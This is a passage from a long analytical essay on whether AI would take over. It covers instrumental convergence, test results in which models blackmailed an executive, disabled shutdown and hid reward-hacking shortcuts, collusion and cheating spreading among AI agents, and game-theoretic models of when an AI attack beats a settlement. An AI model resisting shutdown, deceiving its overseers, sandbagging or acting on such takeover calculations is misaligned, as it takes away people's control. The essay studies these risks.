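Gallow is more sympathetic to the argument than Thorstad is. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are random, and asks what she would probably do. Between any two plans, she is equally likely to prefer either. But when she has more options, she has three biases: towards plans that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later.

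None of these is quite a bias towards power or survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. Because roulette can lead to more choices, random desires make her more likely to play. The same bias might count against removing humans, since other agents constantly force new decisions on her and she might face fewer without them. A bias can also be real but tiny. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either.

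The finding about pairs of plans is less reassuring than it sounds, because different plans can share a first step. If 100 plans are equally likely and 90 of them begin with earning money, the first step will probably be to earn money. This is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind. Whether most plans do begin that way depends on the situation, and Gallow concludes that nobody can settle this by reasoning alone.

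He finds keeping one's goals the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even that one, arguing that an agent that drops a goal doesn't fail to take the means to it, because afterwards it no longer has the goal. But an AI that wants to make paperclips and looks ahead would still expect to make fewer if it let someone remove that goal, so it could have a reason to resist beforehand.

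### When the thesis predicts something

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to preserve what is right in the idea that AI agents would seek power by default. His agents maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. He assumes that they care about something, that no set of goals is impossible, and that swapping the values of two outcomes gives an equally likely set of goals. He defines an agent as having more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes.

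If one choice allows everything another does and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely to take the first. If that choice widens the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to take it. It would even accept some loss or risk to do so.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close off others. Tarsney proves that, for such choices, no measure of power can rank every pair of options in a way that predicts what random agents do. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

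| The agent's goals | Expected value of ruling one out | Expected value of raising one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is happy with every outcome but one wants protection from that outcome, while an agent that is happy with only one outcome wants the best chance of reaching it. Which option gives more useful power therefore depends on what the agent wants.

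The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation is better for an agent of this kind, whatever its goals, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. So instrumental convergence predicts most about an AI that has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, unless it already expects to do very well without it or the attempt would require too great a sacrifice. It predicts much less in a world with many agents, like today's, where none has a realistic chance of such power and seeking it is risky.

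This ties premise 3 to premise 2, because an AI would have more reason to want power if it could get a larger lead. Each premise is therefore more likely to be true if the other is. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and an AI might have a strong aversion to seeking power. He also notes that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If friends are so polite that they would order whatever pizza any of them suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

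### Maximisers and systems that only lean towards a goal

All these results concern agents that consistently pick whatever best serves their goals. Grace doubts that useful AI must be like that. A perfect maximiser has a reason to control anything that could affect its goal. If one maximiser wanted everything to be red and another wanted everything to be a cube, they could in theory settle for red cubes, but they would still compete for the energy to make them.

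Perfect maximisation takes more computation than any physical system could do, so Grace uses the term "pseudo-agent" for anything that merely pushes towards a goal. Her scale starts with a thermostat, moves on to a system that also opens the windows, and much later reaches one that buys research, influences the culture and builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. A machine that followed a huge number of rules such as "if you are in the hallway, go north" could reliably tidy a house without ever looking for strange new ways to do it.

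Companies might prefer machines that are more like the thermostat. Employers often choose people who follow rules over people who advance the firm's interests in unforeseen ways, and an AI that pursued a slightly wrong goal too zealously would be a poor product. Grace imagines an AI that helps make Walmart profitable by planning and forecasting, but isn't the sort of system that would manipulate everyone's brains to sell more groceries. She admits there are also pressures towards maximising. Carlsmith, for instance, argues that systems with goals are better at complicated tasks, so training might produce goals even where nobody intended them.

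Whether an agent has reason to seek power also depends on how far ahead its goals extend. Someone who mainly wants to win the timed chess game in front of them shouldn't spend the time earning money to invest in better chess-playing. Conquest takes a long time to bring benefits, so it makes sense only for an agent that cares about the distant future. Grace observes that people often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years, so there may be little commercial demand for AI with extremely long-term goals.

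This is a strong reason to doubt that most AI systems would want to take over, but a weaker reason to think that none would, and Premise 3 requires only one. Barak and Edelman's critics have described how long-term goals might arise by accident. An AI with a short-term goal could also do serious harm within its deadline. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were apparently only trying to get a good mark.

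### Tests of current models

Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems resist shutdown or act against their operators. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), models managing a fictional company's email could discover that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%.

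The scenario was contrived. It put the threat and the means of blackmail side by side and left the model few other ways to protect itself. Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real use. But Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test, which suggests that the models were not only playing along.

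A similar dispute followed a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, a nonprofit. AI models worked through simple maths problems until a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. OpenAI's o3 disabled the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 of 100 when its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind, in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), argued that the model was just trying to finish its work. When they made clear that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Palisade later reported that some other models interfered with shutdown despite explicit instructions, in one set-up 97% of the time, and that the wording of the prompt made a large difference.

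Rajamanoharan and Nanda's explanation counts against a survival instinct, but not against instrumental convergence, which predicts that an AI would resist shutdown to finish a task. However, a clear instruction was often enough to stop the resistance, which counts against the idea that the AI was a single-minded maximiser.

Newer results are better, though not entirely reassuring. Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) that its Gemini 4 Argon model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Google also described a training run that accidentally penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning, which made its shortcuts harder to detect. The model discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning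 them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

How far good behaviour carries over to new situations may matter more than any single test score. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour in one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on stories about AIs that behaved well also helped. Training directly on cases like the test improved results on that test but not on separate audits. Jack Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed it only in narrow contexts.

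### From current models to much stronger ones

The tests show that language models can act against their operators even if nobody gave them a wish to dominate, and that training can make this much rarer. They are weak evidence of how often a far stronger system would do so. Even for the tested model, 1,000 runs without sabotage don't rule out a sabotage rate of about 0.3%, since a model with that rate would do the same about 5% of the time. At that rate, a model would commit sabotage about 3,000 times in a million similar situations.

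A stronger system may also detect when it is being watched. Rendall and colleagues note that leading models can often recognise tests and sometimes change their behaviour when they do, so a perfect score may be weak evidence of how they behave outside tests.

Current models have also never had a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, the opportunity that matters most in Tarsney's analysis. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence about what a system would do with that chance. Researchers can stage such an opportunity, but an AI capable of taking over the world would probably be good at recognizing that it was staged.

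## One hostile AI or many AIs

An AI with the goals, ability and opportunity to take control could still fail because somebody, possibly another AI, stopped it. Premise 4 is that no rival AI or coalition does so. This is easy to believe if one system gets so far ahead that nothing else can compete with it, but much harder if many AIs of similar strength work for different owners.

### The singleton

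*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls major matters such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic.

A singleton can also contain many independent agents with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom uses "agency" so broadly that he would count all sufficiently advanced societies together as a singleton if they came to accept the same values.

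Bostrom sees some advantages in a singleton, since a good one could end arms races. But if a country becomes tyrannical or ruins its economy, other countries can overtake it, intervene or take in its emigrants. Nobody would be outside a bad singleton to do this. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and that good enough surveillance could make it permanent. He expects that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use its technology to stop others from catching up.

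### What a three-month lead is worth

The usual explanation of how one developer or system might get such a lead is an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Rendall and colleagues describe several feedback loops in which AI improves software, designs better chips or helps manufacture more of them. The software loop could be the fastest because it doesn't require building new factories.

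If the leader is L months ahead and capability doubles every D months, the leader's capability divided by the runner-up's is

2^(L/D).

With a three-month lead and a doubling time of six months, the leader is 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 2³, or 8, times as capable. Capability has no agreed unit, so it may help to think of it as the amount of useful research an AI can do in a day.

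Suppose an AI's capability doubles every six months until it reaches a certain level, and every month after that. A leader three months ahead of the runner-up is 1.4 times as capable when it reaches that level. Over the next three months, the leader's capability grows eightfold, while the runner-up only reaches the level at which the leader sped up. The leader is then eight times as capable as the runner-up, and remains so for as long as both double every month.

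For the ratio to keep growing, each doubling would have to take less time than the last. If the first took a month and each later one took half as long as the one before, the leader would complete all of them within two months (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2), before the runner-up had started. Shortages of chips, electricity or experimental results would end the process at some point. If they ended it after three doublings, the leader would have eight times its starting capability. After 30 doublings, it would have about a billion times its starting capability, and a rival three months behind would hardly matter.

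### The leaders in late 2026

No AI developer has a large lead on public measures. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI and Anthropic were nearly tied in late 2026. Dividing a gap in scores by the pace of progress gives a lead in time. If the top score rose by 12 points a year, for example, a developer three points ahead would lead by about three months. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind.

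These comparisons leave out unreleased models that developers use internally, and the pace of progress in those models seems to have changed. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

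The factor of two is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders cannot check the strongest part of the case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis too.

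Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, argues that doubling the overall pace takes much more than a doubling of researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If only software speeds up, it has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
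2. Better software takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, tripling software progress without extra computing power takes 3² = 9 times as much work. The range is therefore about four to nine.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more work. This brings her estimate to about ten.

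Cotra compares this to researchers who experience ten days for every day that passes outside, though she calls her estimate very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, close to her figure, but people are not very good at judging how much a tool helps them.

METR's finding means that a lead of a given length produces a larger gap in capability. If capability used to double every six months and now doubles every three, a company three months ahead has AI that is 2 times as capable as its rival's, instead of 1.4 times. But AI assistance adds months to a lead only if the leader's AI is better at research than its rivals' AIs. OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models are nearly tied, so both companies presumably get about the same help, unless one is keeping a far better model private.

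Rivals could also catch up without doing the research themselves. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived, since a spy who copied a model's weights would have the finished product. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligence. Neither argument rules out a singleton. A developer might guard its weights well, and an intelligence explosion that took only weeks would leave spies little time. But a slower explosion would probably leave several comparable AIs, which is roughly the situation now.

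### When copies count as one agent

Even one developer's AI may not be a single agent. A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. A company can copy these weights onto thousands of computers and run them all at once. Each copy has its own instructions and context (the text and data it is working with), and normally has no access to what the others are doing.

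This is one AI if we count sets of weights, and thousands if we count running copies. For premise 4, it is more useful to ask whether the copies would work towards the same goal even when some of them could do better by breaking away. If they would, they are effectively one agent, and adding more copies provides no check.

There are good reasons to expect this of copies. If training has given the weights a goal about the world, such as filling it with paperclips, every copy has that goal. A copy would then lose little by being switched off, provided the others carried on. Copies may also cooperate because they reason alike. Imagine two of them in a prisoner's dilemma, where each can betray the other for a small gain, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Each knows that the other is running the same program on the same information, and so will almost certainly make the same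 choice. Betraying would then mean that both betray, so each has a reason not to. (Some decision theorists reject this reasoning, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's.)

But many goals refer to whoever holds them, so copies with the same goal can conflict. If one copy negotiates for a buyer and another for the seller, "get my client the best price" sets them against each other. Copies that have read different documents may also reach different conclusions, and then neither can predict the other by looking at itself. To act together deliberately, they would need to find one another and communicate without their owners noticing. In the attack on Hugging Face, roughly 700 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart coordinated for several days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and InfoQ's *Independent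 Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

### The case for safety in numbers

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, doubts that people need to build a single general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposes that advanced AI could consist of many specialised services. One might translate, another design circuits and a third check the designs, each with a limited task, budget and time. Together they could do everything a superintelligent agent could, including research on better AI, but none would have plans for the world as a whole. Drexler also argues that people could prevent the services from colluding by giving them different training, information and tasks, and by using some to look for faults in others' work.

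Today's AI industry fits this picture only partly. Companies use many AIs for separate jobs, but these are often the same general model with different instructions, and customers want agents that can manage a long project on their own. A set of narrow services would be safer, but somebody has to combine them, and it is convenient to let an AI do that too.

Grace imagines a less orderly version, in which different AIs trade shares, make films, direct traffic or try to win elections for the Democratic Party. They might have somewhat wrong goals without doing much harm, because incentives restrain them. She points out that most particularly evil people avoid doing anything too objectionable because it would not be in their interest. She expects incentives to work less well on more capable agents, which would have less to fear from everyone else.

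titotal argues in *AGI Battle Royale* (2022) that AIs with different goals would be one another's most dangerous enemies. Any AI that wanted to control the world would have to defeat the others as well as humans, and if it waited until it was ready, another might strike first. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of taking over now and a 50% chance if it prepares for another year. Without rivals it should wait. But suppose it has eight rivals, and each has an independent 25% chance of ruining its plans during that year. It then has only a 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10 chance of getting its turn, so waiting gives it about a 5% chance of success, and it does better to attack now. Such an attack would probably fail and would warn people while there was still time to act.

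People would also have AIs on their side, which could look for security holes before attackers found them, watch other AIs' work and report anything suspicious. A hostile AI would then have to outwit systems roughly as capable as itself, which is much harder than outwitting people.

How much safer people are with many AIs than with one depends on whether the AIs fail independently. Suppose ten developers each build a very capable AI, and each AI has a 20% chance of being misaligned.

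| | If the ten fail independently | If all ten fail or succeed together |
|---|---|---|
| At least one is misaligned | 89% | 20% |
| At least six are misaligned | 0.6% | 20% |
| All ten are misaligned | 0.00001% | 20% |

Having more independent AIs makes premise 3 more likely, because one bad system is enough to satisfy it. It also makes premise 4 much less likely, because the bad system would usually face a majority of good ones. If all ten systems fail together, there is no good majority to oppose them. Developers use similar methods, hire from one another and train on much of the same text, so real systems probably fall somewhere between failing independently and failing together. Ten copies of one model would be close to the right-hand column, where all ten fail together.

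### Joining forces, or fighting over people's heads

On Cold Takes, Karnofsky accepts that a balance of power is a reasonable answer to many horror stories about AI. But he thinks it fails if the AIs collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to cooperate against them. Humans would then be up against the combined numbers and resources of all the AIs, including those they had relied on for help.

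AIs that want different things could still cooperate if each expected to get more from a share of the world than from its present position. Whether they could keep such an agreement is a standard problem in game theory. Suppose that in every period each member earns C by cooperating and could earn a larger amount, D, by cheating once. After that the agreement would collapse, and everyone would earn only P from then on. If a member values each period's earnings at δ times those of the period before, cooperating is worth C / (1 − δ) and cheating is worth D + δP / (1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

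δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − P).

With C = 0.20, D = 0.34 and P = 0.08, for example, a member has to value the next period at least 54% as much as the present one. Agreements therefore last better among patient agents, and they depend on whether members can notice cheating. A coalition against humans would have a further problem, because taking over might be a single event. After a successful takeover, the strongest member could turn on the others without fearing later punishment, and weaker members that foresaw this might prefer to warn people.

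People wouldn't necessarily benefit from rivalry among AIs. In the eighteenth century, Native American nations around the Great Lakes got better terms by playing the French and the British against each other, because both empires wanted their trade and their warriors. They lost much of that leverage in 1763, when France gave up Canada. If AIs came to need nothing from people, humans would have no such leverage in a contest among AIs, and might lose their power stations and farmland whoever won.

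### AIs that keep prices high

Economists have had AIs set prices to test whether the AIs would cooperate at people's expense. Two sellers that compete fully charge low prices. They earn more if both keep prices high, and their customers pay more, but each has an incentive to undercut the other.

The sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) were agents based on the open-source model DeepSeek-R1. Nobody told them to collude. The researchers made an agent patient or short-sighted by telling it how far ahead to maximise its profits.

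| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two patient agents, one a larger model than the other | 21% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal data on past prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The results largely fit the theory. Agents that differed in patience or information colluded less, and with five sellers lasting collusion did not emerge. But a difference in model size hardly mattered, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Unequal AIs may therefore cooperate quite easily, which weakens the hope that a superintelligence and weaker AIs could never reach an agreement.

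Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested models from four companies in markets with four sellers that could not communicate. The values of C, D and P above come from this experiment. A seller earned 0.20 per period if all four charged the monopoly price, could earn 0.34 by undercutting the rest, and earned 0.08 under full competition. Lee ran every market 20 times for 200 periods and measured how much of the possible gain from collusion the sellers obtained.

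Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 obtained 79% of it, four copies of a small Gemini model 72%, and four copies of a DeepSeek model 24%. Four copies of GPT-5 nano obtained none, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level and never settled. Although the copies had separate owners and competing instructions, some behaved almost like a single seller.

Mixing the models didn't reliably help customers. Lee's mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the single-model markets for the same models, because Gemini opened at a high price and the others followed. Only the market with one model from each company was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. This somewhat supports Drexler's advice, but suggests that a little diversity may not be enough.

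Lee used each company's cheapest model and set its reasoning as low as possible, so the results may not apply to stronger systems. The AIs in both studies were also doing what their owners had asked, which was to make money, even though high prices hurt customers. To join a coalition against humanity, AIs would have to betray their owners, and pricing experiments don't test whether they would.

### How cheating spreads

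Bad behaviour can also spread from one AI to another without any agreement between them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with several tests, including a faulty one that correct code would always fail. Vaid told the agents not to use tricks to get past the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

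Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of submitted code. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents had the same weights and the same rule against cheating, so the difference came almost entirely from what they saw.

When an AI reviewer examined the code, it approved only one of 172 cheats, but this didn't stop other agents from cheating. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, almost always marked as rejected, 59 cheated themselves. They may have learned a method from the record as well as taking it as permission.

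Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent began cheating to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Warnings from honest agents helped a great deal if they came early. In one experiment where the record didn't mark the cheat as accepted, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning in the team's chat reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. But after the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

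These results weaken the hope that many AIs would check one another independently. Ten honest agents may all become dishonest after seeing the same example, much as in the right-hand column of the table above. But copying a trick falls far short of joining a conspiracy, and the habit didn't always last. All 3,055 agents followed the rule when their networks moved on to a second problem. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted, so AI teams don't inevitably copy cheats. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

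### Teams in which nobody checks

Agents can also fail as guards because each leaves the job to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

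The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose between saving lives and saving money. The test had 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 27 cases would cost at least 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient.

Each team had eight programmers and a project manager, who divided the work into eight parts. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. With Claude Opus 4.7 the gap was 36 points, but with two less capable models it was five points or less. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. So the problem doesn't simply grow with capability, and a good result on one task is weak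 evidence of how teams will do on another.

The researchers had another model read the transcripts to find out what went wrong. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, or to try to fix it if they did notice. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and have long studied it in people who witness an emergency. In a statistical analysis, these differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for about 84% of the gap between single agents and teams in the sepsis task, but much less of it in the news task.

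The most effective approach was to put one agent in charge of safety, with the authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. Group chats didn't reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

Using more AIs to watch other AIs may not make a system safer, and someone has to be responsible for the whole system. But agents that do only their assigned part of a job would be bad at conspiring, since a secret takeover would require many of them to do work that nobody had assigned them.

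### Whether domination needs a single agent

The argument for domination applies whether there is one AI or many, and whether or not they cooperate. A single AI in control would be the simplest case, and a coalition could have the same effect if its members kept cooperating. Humans also lose the ability to decide their own future if several AIs fight over the world and people cannot overrule any of them, or if many AIs gradually displace people without planning to.

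A takeover requires more than domination in general does, because it involves deliberate action against human wishes. Either at least one AI must be able to defeat everyone else, or several must cooperate for long enough to succeed. Evidence that AIs differ, compete and sometimes report one another therefore counts more against a takeover than against domination in general.

This also means that premise 4 is slightly too weak as a test of safety, because a rival AI could stop the first one and then take its place. People would be safe only if they could still overrule the winner, which depends on the goals of the remaining AIs and on how much power people have when the contest ends.

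## Fighting, bargaining and gradual loss of control

An AI that no rival can stop still has to decide whether taking control is worth the risk. Premise 5 is that it does better by taking control than by settling with people. A settlement could, for example, give the AI a share of the world's computers or a promise not to switch it off. People could also lose control without any AI making this choice, by handing over the work of their companies, armies and ministries to AI one job at a time.

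### When an attack pays

Let W be the value to the AI of a successful takeover, L its loss from a failed one, S the value of a settlement and p its chance of success. An attempt is worth pW − (1 − p)L on average, so it beats settling only if

p > (S + L) / (W + L).

Suppose W is 100 and L is 20. If people offer a settlement worth 60, the AI should attack only if its chance of success is above 80/120, or about 0.67. If they offer one worth 10, the threshold falls to 30/120, or 0.25. An AI with an even chance of winning would accept the first offer but reject the second and fight.

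S can also be negative. If the AI expects its owners to delete it even if it doesn't attack, and deletion is also the worst outcome of a failed attack, then S is −20 and the threshold is zero, so even a tiny chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile.

Grace thinks that takeover is a poor way to achieve most goals. She gives the example of wanting some good romance. Ruling the universe would help a little if it took no effort, but it would take so much effort and so many resources that she finds the idea laughable. For a goal like this, a takeover is worth hardly more than a settlement. If S is 95 and the other numbers stay the same, the AI needs a 96% chance of success.

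The usual reply is that takeover gets easier as AI gets more capable. Greater ability raises p, and it may lower L if the AI can hide its part in a failed attempt or keep copies of itself elsewhere. Grace agrees that takeover would probably be easier for an AI than for her. She asks whether it would be so much easier that a laughable plan becomes the best one, and nobody has measured how much easier it would be.

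The same inequality gives the smallest settlement that would keep the peace, p(W + L) − L. If W is 100 and L is 20, that settlement is 40 when the AI has a 50% chance of winning, 88 at 90% and 98.8 at 99%. A very strong AI would settle only for something nearly as good as victory. People could provide that if its goals took few resources to satisfy, but not if it always wanted more. An AI that disliked harming people would also accept less, because the harm would make victory worth less to it.

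### Why bargains fail

War destroys things both sides want, so there should be some agreement both would prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon set out this puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). In his example, two players can divide $100 peacefully, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with a 50% chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

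More generally, if one side has a chance p of winning a war, and the losses from fighting would be a for that side and b for its opponent, both sides prefer to war any division that gives the first side a share between p − a and p + b. If an AI had a 90% chance of winning and each side's losses from fighting would be 5% of what was at stake, the AI's share would be between 85% and 95%. A peace that gave AI systems 90% of the say over the future would avoid a war, but people might still have lost control.

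Fearon gives three reasons why rational opponents might fight anyway, though he finds the last less convincing than the others:

- They have private information about their strength and reasons to misrepresent it.
- They cannot trust each other to keep an agreement.
- They want something that they cannot divide.

The 1904 war between Russia and Japan illustrates the problem of private information. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, so they offered no real compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese knew more about both armies, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and revealing the plan of attack would have spoiled it. In the $100 example, if both players are sure they will win, each demands at least $80 and no split is possible.

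An AI would face the same difficulty. It could prove its strength by revealing a security hole, but people would then close the hole. It might also deliberately do badly on tests, and people would then underestimate it and offer too little.

Agreements are hard to trust when the balance of power is shifting. Suppose people have a 90% chance of defeating an AI this year but only a 10% chance in any later year. Controlling everything this year is worth 1 to them, and each later year is worth 90% of the one before, so controlling everything for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A war subtracts 1, whether they win or lose.

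Humans do better to fight now, when they can expect 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. If they wait, the AI can let them have everything this year, but that is worth only 1. From next year a war would be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 to them, so they could no longer get anything by threatening one.

Both sides would prefer a deal that permanently gave people 8.5 out of 10, since the AI could expect at most 1 from fighting this year. But nothing would make the AI keep the deal once it was stronger. Fearon stresses that fighting can break out for this reason even when each side understands the other's motives perfectly. The weakening side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. An AI that expected such an attack would have a reason to hide its abilities or to strike first.

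A rising power can sometimes avoid war by limiting its own strength. An AI might accept a cap on its computing power, provided people could check that it had no hidden machines. Concessions that strengthen the rising power are riskier. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Giving an AI chips, robots or network access carries a similar risk, because whoever gets them is better placed to make the next demand.

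Fearon doubts that many disputes are over things that truly can't be divided. Even when only one prince can take the throne, rivals can pay each other, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts. Control over an AI's off switch could also be divided, though it seems all-or-nothing. An agreement could let people switch off only some machines, or only after giving notice. A bigger obstacle is that neither side could rely on the other to keep the agreement.

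### Legal rights for AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein argue that present law pushes humans and AIs towards conflict. They consider AIs of roughly human ability whose goals differ from ours. They treat humans and these AIs as two players, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack means trying to disempower the other side permanently, so a human attack includes shutting an AI down or retraining it.

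| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Against a peaceful opponent it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000, and against a hostile one it gets 1,000 instead of 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had kept the peace.

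The payoffs reflect the law, which treats an AI as its owner's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%, and police and courts will take the company's side. The AI can foresee that the company will switch it off, so threatening to punish it for bad behaviour does little more to deter it.

Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. AIs and people could then make billions of ordinary contracts, in which people might, for instance, provide computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. An attack would end all this trade. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because after a successful attack nobody would be left to sue. Salib and Goldstein also reject the more obvious remedy, a right not to be switched off, because people could not credibly promise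 to go on honouring it as AIs became more powerful, and because it would help AIs only by making people worse off.

To see the effect in the table, suppose future trade is worth an extra T to each side, but only if neither attacks. Peace is then worth 3,000 + T, while attacking a peaceful partner is still worth 5,000, so keeping the peace is better if T is above 2,000. But a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by holding back. Trade therefore makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because each side must also believe the other wants peace. Fearon thinks a few states could settle this kind of problem by talking, if it were their only problem.

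Property would also give AIs something to lose, so fines could deter them. Salib and Goldstein consider the risk that AIs would spend their earnings on preparing an attack, but still expect the rights to do more good than harm. Having no property, pay or votes helps to keep AIs weak, though Grace imagines some so persuasive that people might give them power after hearing that they are an oppressed minority. Legal rights would remove part of that protection but give AIs a stronger reason to keep the peace. This is a good trade if the AIs could become dangerous without any rights, but not otherwise.

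The proposal would also be less effective against the strongest systems. Salib and Goldstein accept that some future AIs might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them, but they add that human work could remain valuable even to a superintelligence for a long time.

### What people could still sell

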